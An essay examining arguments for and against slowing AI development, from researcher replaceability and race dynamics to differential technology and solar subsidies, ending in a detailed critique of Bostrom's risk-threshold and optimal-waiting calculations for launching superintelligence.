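AI researchers may also be harder to replace than the usual argument assumes. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, once made replaceability one of its main ideas, but now gives it less weight because employers often leave a skilled job unfilled when the best candidate refuses it. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so whoever joins doesn't take anyone else's place. Drago thinks AI is unusually short of talent, and says that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and then,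 reportedly, another half a billion when the researcher refused. Meta disputed reports of such an offer, but AI companies pay their best researchers far more than they would if substitutes were easy to find. Those researchers can probably speed up or delay AI more than an average engineer can, so they deserve more of the credit and the blame.

One person's refusal can also influence other people, an effect the philosopher Jonathan Glover called a spiral. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) gives the example of a party that always loses. One more vote won't win the election, but it may help keep other supporters from giving up. Similarly, a well-known researcher who resigns might make colleagues reconsider their work. Resignations could also backfire if the people who leave are the ones who cared most about safety.

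### Refusing when it makes no difference

Some people think it can be wrong to take part in something harmful even when refusing would change nothing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) describes Glover's example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if you turn it down. MacAskill's *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014) considers two objections to taking morally controversial jobs for good ends, one based on harm and the other on integrity. The objection from harm is easy to understand in extreme cases, since a hired killer is still a murderer even if another killer would have shot the same victim an hour later.

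Nielsen writes that Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, after it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing one. Rotblat knew that leaving would not affect whether the Allies built or used the bomb. The project's head of security wrongly accused him of being a spy. In the 1950s, Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Nielsen credits those meetings with helping bring about later treaties.

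A calculation made in 1944 would have included only Rotblat's effect on the bomb, which was close to zero, and left out Pugwash, the most important thing he went on to do. This doesn't prove that he was right to leave, because he could not have foreseen Pugwash and might have founded it even if he had stayed.

### Better us than them

Altman's email assumed that anyone who held back would be replaced by someone worse. MacAskill has made a similar argument about individuals. A critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre summarizes it as the view that if somebody is going to take a well-paid job on Wall Street, it had better be an altruist who will give much of the money away. The critic objects that the people who turned mortgages into securities did more harm than all their earnings could undo. This objection is strong against the industry as a whole but weaker against an individual employee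 who really is replaceable.

Companies and governments are harder to replace than a single banker, and their rivals react to them. Suppose a careless company has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first to build a very powerful AI system, and a careful company has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it enters and has an even chance of winning, the risk is

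0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 per cent.

So far it is right to compete, but competition may lead both companies to cut short their safety tests. If that adds five percentage points to each company's risk, the benefit of competing disappears, and if it adds more, the careful company's attempt to prevent a catastrophe has made one more likely.

Nobody knows the real figures, but AI companies do respond to each other in this way. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. In 2021 several senior people left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. After ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to release competing products. The founders of all three newer companies said they would make AI safer, but each company gave the others one more competitor. Their defenders can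 fairly reply that Google and Meta would have continued without them, and that some of their safety methods have spread through the industry.

A false belief about a race can also start one. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of the United States in missiles, when the Soviets had only a handful that could reach America. The United States built a thousand Minuteman missiles over the next decade, and the Soviets eventually built more than a thousand of their own. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen the American build-up, acknowledged that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

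In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Burga and Hwang make a better case for staying ahead. They argue that only the United States and China can realistically build the AI technology on which others will depend, and that no other strong democracy could take over if the United States lost its lead. They support American export controls but say these cannot preserve the lead for ever, so they have little point unless the country uses the time to steer AI development in a better direction.

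On this view a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time, so it is hard to justify skipping safety work because of the race. Fist and colleagues say that private investment in AI in the United States was more than ten times that of any other country. That comparison leaves out what the Chinese government spends, but a country with anything like that advantage can probably take the time to be careful.

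### Changing the order of inventions

Even if people will eventually invent everything on some fixed list, they may be able to choose what comes first. Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, which sets no dates, is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively cease, for instance because of a catastrophe.

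Bostrom also proposed differential technological development, in 2002, and he meant it to include slowing down dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. The two ideas fit together. Suppose a tool for designing deadly viruses will arrive in ten years and a reliable defence in thirteen, and that each year without the defence brings a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe in the three-year gap is

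1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 per cent.

If governments delay the tool by one year and bring the defence forward by two, both are still invented, but the gap between them closes and that risk disappears.

Nielsen doubts that even the list is fixed. He accepts that technology may be nearly inevitable in its early stages, but argues that the number of possible designs later grows so fast that people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten components out of a hundred, and testing them all at a rate of a million a year would take 17 million years.

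Nielsen and Bostrom disagree less than it appears. Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, and many designs can provide the same capability. People may never build most possible aircraft, but they were still likely to learn to fly. Some dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, depend on the capability rather than the particular design, and leaving millions of other possible viruses undesigned would make the world little safer. Nielsen is more persuasive about technologies whose effects depend on their details, such as surveillance systems, which could let officials read everyone's messages or only confirm that nobody is making a weapon.

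In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed Bostrom's principle into what he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Fist and colleagues describe his essay as a response to both the danger that new technologies might cause a disaster and the opposite danger that governments trying to prevent one might take away people's freedom. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that only constant surveillance or a single world authority might stop people from misusing very destructive technologies. A good air filter, by contrast, protects a building without anyone having to watch the people inside.

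Fist and colleagues think this strategy suits some fields better than others. In cybersecurity, an AI system that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who can often release a fix quickly. For example, Google's Big Sleep system found a flaw known only to attackers in SQLite, a widely used database program, and engineers fixed it. Defense is harder in biology, because a virus could spread faster than governments could install protective equipment. For biology, Fist and colleagues would also restrict dangerous capabilities, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order check what customers are asking for.

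Their main precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce covid vaccines in about nine months. It is good evidence that public money can get a protective technology to people sooner. But scientists had been working on mRNA vaccines for decades, and Moderna had injected its first volunteers before the programme began in May 2020. A government that wants a defence quickly may need to fund the research long before it knows what the threat will be.

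### How subsidies made solar power cheap

Drago's best example of people changing the order of technologies is renewable energy, and the figures are clearest for solar panels. According to Our World in Data, a solar module cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Electricity from new large solar plants fell from $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 to $40 in 2019, while electricity from new coal plants fell only from $111 to $109.

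Solar panel prices fell by about 20 per cent each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. At that rate, halving the price takes about three doublings, or eight times the capacity. This required people to buy panels while coal was still much cheaper. The first customers were space agencies, which had no other practical way to power satellites. Governments later subsidised other buyers. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, many times the wholesale price of electricity, and Chinese manufacturers expanded partly to meet the demand.

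The subsidies were expensive. The German research institute RWI put the extra cost of panels installed up to 2011 at roughly €100 billion. Prices might also have fallen for other reasons, since lower prices increase sales as well as result from them. In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012.

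It matters a great deal whether solar panels become cheap in 2015 or 2045, because a coal plant's carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. A determinist may be right that solar power would have become cheap eventually, but people still changed the date and the order, and that was valuable.

Drago overstates how far this has gone. He writes that renewables are close to half of total electricity production, but in 2024 they produced about a third of the world's electricity, including about 7 per cent from solar panels. Renewables are nearly half of generating capacity, but capacity measures maximum output, and solar panels produce nothing at night.

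### AI that assists workers

Drago hopes companies can do for worker-assisting AI what governments did for solar power. Mechanize's founders accept that AI will assist people while its abilities are still limited, but they expect fully autonomous machines to outcompete assistive ones in the long run.

Drago replies that assistive AI can improve through use, as solar panels did. There are more individual workers than companies, so a firm selling to workers has more customers to learn from and can try new versions sooner. People afraid of losing their jobs will also pay for tools that help keep them employed. He suggests three kinds of product: personal AI systems that learn what their owner knows and values, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His company is building the first kind, so he has a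 commercial interest in his argument, as Mechanize's founders do in theirs.

Drago is right that timing matters. Workers can pay for assistive AI only while they have wages, and if automation comes first, the market he is counting on could disappear. But giving employees better tools does not save their employer the cost of their wages. Drago wrote in late 2025, when he could point to how often AI agents failed, and his case gets weaker as agents become more reliable.

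Chess is a discouraging precedent. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, and for some years people cited this as proof that humans and machines work best together. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. But airlines still put two pilots on a large passenger jet, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Regulators require every airline to have two, so no airline can undercut the others by removing one. Human work could last longer than Mechanize expects in jobs where the law requires a person or customers insist on one.

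If workers lose this contest, how much that matters depends on what happens to them afterwards. Drago quotes Barnett's forecast, published before the Mechanize essay, of about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The founders answer that people could live on government support, investments or charity, and that rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago replies that in many countries funded by oil revenue, rulers who do not depend on their people's work have spent little on them. Barnett himself has said that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AI could leave them worse off.

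### Limits on choosing the order

Markets will pay for only some kinds of safety. Nielsen points out that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years, because crashes cost airlines money immediately. Companies have much less reason to prevent harm that appears decades later or falls on people who are not their customers, as with asbestos. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, much of it because building codes require it. Defences against the dangers of AI may need similar laws and public money.

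It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen argues that this is true of alignment research. Training chatbots to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers made them safer in one sense, but it also made them much easier to sell, which brought more money into developing stronger models. More generally, he thinks any deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses. For example, knowing how a virus evades the immune system can help one person deliver a gene therapy and another make a disease more dangerous.

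Experts are often wrong about what a technology will do. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million, because a form of lithium they thought would stay inert took part in the reaction. Predicting which inventions will lead to which others is even harder. Fist and colleagues note that the chips now used to train AI descend from chips designed for video games. Someone trying to slow down dangerous AI in 1995 would have had no reason to worry about video game chips.

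Rivals make it harder to slow a technology down than to speed one up. A country can develop better vaccines without anyone's permission, and its neighbours will probably benefit from them. But it can delay a dangerous tool only if everyone else who could build one cooperates. Even defensive technology can alarm other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences because each feared the other might strike first if it felt safe from retaliation.

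Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on the DNA of about 128,000 genomes, shows how easily others could undo one developer's restraint. Its makers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But they released the model and its training code publicly. They acknowledge that further training might get around this exclusion, and Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would. Companies developing gene therapies have a legitimate commercial reason to try such training.

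## The lives lost to delay and the risk worth taking

When developers hold back a model like Evo 2, patients may wait longer for gene therapies that it could have helped to design, and some may die waiting. Supporters of acceleration make the same argument about AI as a whole. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths "a form of murder" if an AI would have prevented them but someone stopped it from existing. He thought AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

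Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower progress on AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. On the first question, an open letter that March had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and general models are useful in medicine too. The second question is the stronger objection, because Andreessen counted the deaths that slower AI progress would cause but not those that AI might cause.

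"Murder" is also the wrong word. A gunman who stops a surgeon mid-operation is to blame for the patient's death, but a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure hasn't killed the people who needed it. A government that pauses AI falls somewhere in between. It uses force, but the treatments it blocks haven't been invented yet, and it acts to prevent other deaths. Frances Kelsey would not have been a murderer if thalidomide had turned out to be safe. Still, anyone arguing for delay has to count the people who die because a cure came late, whatever we call the cause.

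### How many lives a delay could cost

Mechanize's founders make a calmer version of the argument. Besides cures that could lengthen billions of lives, Barnett and colleagues hope full automation might let people end chronic pain, improve their own minds and feel more joy. They put no numbers on these gains. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does, and he starts from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. Over a year that comes to

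170,000 × 365 ≈ 62 million deaths,

or 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. At that rate, about 7 million people will die during a delay as long as Anthropic's six weeks.

The delay itself would lead to fewer deaths. Putting off one company's training run by six weeks may put off medical cures by much less, since other companies and existing models carry on. No cure will prevent every death, and new treatments need trials and factories before they reach most patients. If the delay held up the cures by two weeks and they prevented half of all deaths, about 1.2 million people would die who could have been saved, which is still a terrible loss. The victims would be people who die just before the cures arrive, whenever that is, rather than those who die this month, whom no AI could save in time.

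An AI that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion people, so lowering the chance of that by 0.76 percentage points would save 62 million lives on average. Even someone who blames a year's delay for all 62 million deaths that year should therefore favour the delay if it lowers the chance by more than 0.76 points. Whether a year's delay would do so depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk.

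### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a starker choice, between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if superintelligence fails, everyone dies at once, and that if it succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

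If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

At a 90 per cent risk, for example, life expectancy would be 140 years, more than three times what people have now. That figure is an average over a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies immediately and a 10 per cent chance that people live for 1,400 years on average.

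The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Bostrom's general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly hazard rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. In the first example they are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life became twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97 to 98.6 per cent for 1,400-year lives, and from 33 to 67 per cent for 60-year lives. If life became half as good, 60 years of it would be worth less than the 40 years people already have, so launching would be a mistake even if it carried no risk.

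A hazard rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, more than three times the true figure. The true rate is lower because most people are young or middle-aged and their risk of dying is still small. The overestimate does not affect the threshold, which depends only on life expectancy, but it makes a short delay look deadlier than it would be.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some opponents of superintelligence have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for severe heart disease. Someone who refuses Russian roulette is safe, but a heart patient who refuses surgery may live only a few more months. The operation is much more dangerous than any single day of waiting, yet it could give the patient many more years in better health. Whether to have it depends on how much risk the patient can tolerate, how impatient they are,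 and whether a better surgeon may become available later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies.

He is right that life without superintelligence is not safe. But the patient in his analogy is much sicker than most people. The average person has forty years left, and few surgeons would offer a healthy 30-year-old an operation with a serious chance of death. Surgeons can also estimate the risk from how many earlier patients died, whereas nobody has launched a superintelligence, so any figure for *x* is a guess. And failed heart surgery kills only the patient, while a superintelligence could kill our children too.

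### Whether success would bring such long lives

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out progress against accidents, infections and suicidal depression, and the possibility of copying minds into computers. The prediction is still very speculative. Even Amodei, whose essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about how much good AI could do, concedes that such forecasts are unavoidably guesses.

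Suppose that a launch we survive has only a 10 per cent chance of giving people 1,400-year lives, and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. Life expectancy after surviving the launch would then be

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years,

and the threshold would fall to 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance it would fall to 25 per cent. Bostrom's argument can therefore survive a lot of doubt about medicine. That is partly a reason to distrust it, though, because a large enough promise can outweigh almost any doubt. If someone promised lives of a million years, even a one in a thousand chance that they were right would bring the threshold back to 96 per cent.

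The average also doesn't show who gets the treatment. If superintelligence gave 1,400-year lives to a tenth of humanity and no extra years to the rest, average life expectancy would again be 176 years, but nine in ten people would have risked their lives for someone else's benefit.

Several readers of the paper objected that death is not the worst possible outcome, because an AI, or a few people who controlled one, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would be about 49 per cent instead of 97. Bostrom points out that the 97 per cent figure could also be too low, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, the acceptable chance of building one could then be as high as 100 per cent.

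Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. If ordinary medicine had a 20 per cent chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years, and the threshold would fall to 78 per cent. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify waiting much longer, and says that less advanced AI might help to find one. He calculates how a sharp fall in death rates would change his results, but does not estimate how likely that fall is. This is an important gap in a paper about existing people, especially for the young, who are most likely to live to see such a treatment.

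### What the extra years are worth

Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them immediately if they lost. Bostrom thinks many would still refuse if the bet also came with $10,000 or one more year of life. So most people are risk-averse about their lifespans and value each extra year less than the one before.

His formula for this makes the value of a life of *x* years proportional to

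*x*^(1 − γ),

where γ measures risk aversion. At γ = 0 every year counts equally. Bostrom's main figure is 0.26, which he takes from research in health economics. A 1,400-year life is then about 14 times as valuable as a 40-year life, although it is 35 times as long. That lowers the threshold only from 97 to 93 per cent.

I doubt that 0.26 captures how cautious people are. Someone with that attitude and 40 years left would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for another 40 years, and I don't think many people would. With γ at 0.9, the threshold for 1,400-year lives falls to 30 per cent. At 1 or above, the formula rules out any risk of immediate death, which can't be right either, because people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road. Bostrom also tried a formula in which people become more cautious as the stakes rise. It gave broadly similar results in most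 of his cases, but its results were much more cautious when the gains were largest.

Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive, makes more difference. The hazard rates in this model already include the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, so impatience is the only reason left to discount. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. This reduces 40 years of remaining life to the equivalent of 18, and 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, so the threshold drops to 44 per cent.

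Many people are impatient in this way, and a calculation meant to serve their interests has to account for that. Some philosophers still regard such impatience as irrational, since a toothache in ten years will hurt as much as one today. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Life expectancy after success | Other assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
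|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% |
| 1,400 years | Risk aversion of 0.26 | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discounting | 44% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discounting, life twice as good, risk aversion of 0.26 | 61% |
| 60 years | None | 33% |
| 60 years | Risk aversion of 0.26 | 26% |
| 60 years | 3% discounting | 15% |

All these figures are well above 5 per cent, the median estimate of existential catastrophe in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. So if the only alternative were never to build superintelligence, and only the lifespans of living people mattered, launching would look like a good bet on that estimate. But developers could also wait and launch a safer system later, and launching now may be much worse than waiting even if it is better than never launching.

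### The old, the sick and the poor

How much risk a person should accept depends on their age and circumstances. At a 3 per cent discount rate, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 80 per cent for a 1,400-year life, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 34 per cent. People who are ill, poor or miserable have more to gain and less to lose than those who are comfortable, so Bostrom concludes that they should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal.

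Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. On this view, society should give extra weight to the people who want to hurry. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, and so less reason to wait, because their lower life expectancy outweighs their younger age.

It is not obvious whether an old person is worse off than a young one, because the old have fewer years left but have already had more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim just for having lived less. If total lifespan is what matters, he thinks people in rich countries who are now around 80 may be the worst off, since older people have already lived longer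 and younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress.

The strongest support for waiting comes from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If so, society should protect the young, who could lose decades in a failed launch, while the old would gain little from success. Bostrom rejects this view and suspects that people hold it because old age now brings pain and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

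That study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it may also count against haste. If very sick people in their eighties won't give up more than a month of a year of life for excellent health, they may not want to risk the whole year either. The argument from poverty also assumes that the poor would receive the treatment. At the end of 2021, a year after rich countries began vaccinating people against covid, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Poor people might likewise wait years to benefit from a successful launch, even though a launch that went wrong would kill them as surely as rich people.

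### Nobody has asked the patients

A heart patient signs a consent form before treatment. Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent to the risk from AI, and thinks the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work on extinction risk, describes Bostrom's paper as a shock. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

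Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree to a launch. He does not ask for everyone's consent, because requiring it would amount to a ban, which even he says might be too much. Defenders of a launch could answer that a ban also affects people who have not consented to it, such as a woman dying of cancer who might gladly take a 20 per cent risk to live. If 60 per cent of the world voted in favour, more than three billion people would be forced to take the risk, while a 60 per cent vote against would deny about as many people a chance they wanted.

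However, supporters of a launch who lose the vote keep the lives they have and can try to persuade others later, whereas if opponents lose, they and everyone else may be dead the next day. That difference is a reason to require more than a bare majority before a launch, but it does not settle how large the majority should be or who would organise the vote.

Häggström also thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want. He expects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the offer absurd. One could reply that they had not thought it through, since they already take small risks for much smaller rewards. Häggström calls it paternalism to overrule people on those grounds. He does not reject all paternalism, but he objects to it when it means accepting a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone.

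### Wanting children and humanity to survive

People also care about others. An old man might want superintelligence soon for himself but later for the sake of his granddaughter, who has time to wait for a safer version. Bostrom replies that the granddaughter may want it sooner so that her grandfather lives to see it. He guesses that the two kinds of concern roughly cancel out.

That may be true of the date, but extinction would also destroy everything the old man hoped would outlast him. If he dies of heart disease, his granddaughter will grieve and then have a life of her own, perhaps with children, whereas she would die too if superintelligence killed everyone. Many people make sacrifices for things they will never see finished, such as a family farm or a political cause, and a gamble on longer lives puts all of these at risk at once.

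A person can object to this without counting the welfare of future people. The old man exists now and wants the human race to continue, so a person-affecting view that gives weight to preferences should include that wish. Bostrom's calculation leaves it out because he measures only the length and quality of people's lives. A critic in an online discussion of the paper argued that counting only existing people, and only the length and quality of their lives, doesn't represent what people want, even if each restriction is defensible on its own. Bostrom conceded that people have such preferences but said they belonged in a separate analysis. The strength of these preferences is uncertain. Supporters of his approach cite falling birth rates and how little governments do for the distant future as evidence that they are weak, while his critics reply that someone can care much less about posterity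 than about the living and still be horrified by extinction.

### Killing 97 per cent to lengthen the lives of 3 per cent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Another reader saw that this makes two very different proposals equivalent. In one, there is a 97 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone. In the other, it is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and the survivors live for 1,400 years. Either way, life expectancy is

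0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

slightly more than the 40 years people have now.

Most people would find the second proposal monstrous. The reader argues that the first is worse if we care even slightly about humanity's future, because the survivors in the second could have children and rebuild. So anyone who would refuse to kill 97 per cent of humanity to benefit the rest should refuse the gamble too.

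The first of Bostrom's three answers was that he never said a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. The simple model identifies only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and his later models add some of what it leaves out. This is a fair correction, but the reader's comparison also works at lower risks. At 20 per cent, the equivalent would be killing 1.6 billion people so that the other 6.6 billion could live longer, which is still monstrous.

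He also suggested that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and many moral philosophers would agree. But if killing is worse than letting people die, that counts against his own comparison, which gives a death from a failed launch no more weight than a death from old age. And a company that launches a superintelligence does more than allow progress to continue, because it takes the action that may kill everyone.

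His last answer was that a lottery leaves people very unequal, even if everyone has the same chance beforehand. That inequality is bad, but it is hard to believe that the survivors' deaths would improve the outcome by making everyone equal.

### One moral view among several

Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that it should hurry if nothing matters except the interests of existing people. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and he has nightmares about politicians taking Bostrom's paper literally.

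Bostrom does state the restriction. His subtitle refers to "existing people", he leaves the impersonal view for later work, and he writes in the conclusion that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the online discussion he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes. His earlier work started from the impersonal view and usually reached much more cautious conclusions.

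Philosophers often work out what one theory implies without accepting it, and Bostrom is entitled to do the same. But his presentation makes the restriction easy to miss. The first sentence of the abstract compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, without mentioning whose interests count. The paper ends with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then being prepared to pause before using it fully. Bostrom offers this only to readers who want his findings compressed into advice, but a slogan is easier for a busy minister to remember than the conditions attached to it.

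## How long to wait for safer AI

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy could also put the operation off until a better surgeon is available, at the risk of dying first. Developers of superintelligence may likewise be able to delay launching it until it is safer. The 97 per cent threshold does not account for this option, because it comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long developers should wait.

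### When to stop waiting

The calculation keeps the two hazard rates from the simpler model, *m*₀ = 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. It also includes safety progress: further work lowers *P*, the chance that a launch would kill everyone, at a yearly rate *g*. If *g* is 10 per cent, a *P* of 50 per cent falls to 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two.

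Waiting one more year changes average life expectancy in three ways:

- The risk falls by *g* × *P*. Since a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, this adds *gP*/*m*₁ years.
- A share *m*₀ of people die during the year and lose their chance, 1 − *P*, of a very long life. This takes away *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years.
- Nearly everyone gets another year of ordinary life, which adds about 1.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains only just match the loss:

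*gP*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

Solving for *P* gives the risk at which to launch:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*g* + *m*₀) = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.1 + 0.025) ≈ 19 per cent.

At a risk of 50 per cent, for example, another year of safety work lowers the risk by five percentage points, which adds 70 years of life expectancy, while the deaths during that year subtract only 17.5. At a risk of 10 per cent, the work adds 14 years and the deaths subtract 31.5, so it is better to launch.

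A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about nine years to fall to 19 per cent. On these assumptions, waiting that long raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. Appendix A of Bostrom's paper uses the same rule but has the risk fall continuously instead of once a year, which changes the risk at launch to 18.6 per cent and the wait to 9.4 years.

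The rule sets the level of risk at which to launch, not a date. If a government repeats the calculation every year and safety work has gone as expected, the risk will be lower each time and the remaining wait a year shorter. This addresses one reader's worry that the government would get the same answer every year and never launch.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The table gives some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculated.

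| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best waiting time is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting gains little. If it improves very slowly, people die of old age while the risk hardly falls. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a maximum wait of about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8 per cent a year. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once.

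So the less researchers know about making AI safe, the sooner developers should launch it, at least for the slower rates of safety progress in the table. With no safety progress, waiting gains nothing, and developers again have to choose between launching AI now and never launching it.

Some of these results no longer hold with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. A 50 per cent risk that never falls is then not worth taking. If the risk falls by 0.1 per cent a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 142 years. Nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then, so for them this amounts to never launching.

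Other assumptions make less difference to the nine-year example. Discounting lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years, because delay then postpones a better life as well as a longer one. Adding Bostrom's main figure for risk aversion lengthens it to 8.4 years.

The best date also matters less than it appears from the table. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is eight months. A reader who recoded the model found that waiting 11 years would lower life expectancy by a tenth, from 1,120 years to 1,008, but would cut the chance of killing everyone from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Someone who cared even moderately about humanity's survival, as distinct from their own, might well accept that. The same reader found a misprint in Bostrom's table, which gives a wait of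 14 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year. The correct figure is about 31 years.

### The death rate in the model is too high

The overstated hazard rate of 1/40, which made no difference to the choice between now and never, does affect how long to wait. With the true death rate of 0.76 per cent a year, the launch risk in the main example becomes

(0.0076 − 0.0007) / (0.1 + 0.0076) ≈ 6 per cent,

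and the wait from a 50 per cent risk grows from nine years to about twenty. This check is my own arithmetic, not Bostrom's. His appendix turns the 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly death rate, but he does not compare that rate with the number of people who actually die.

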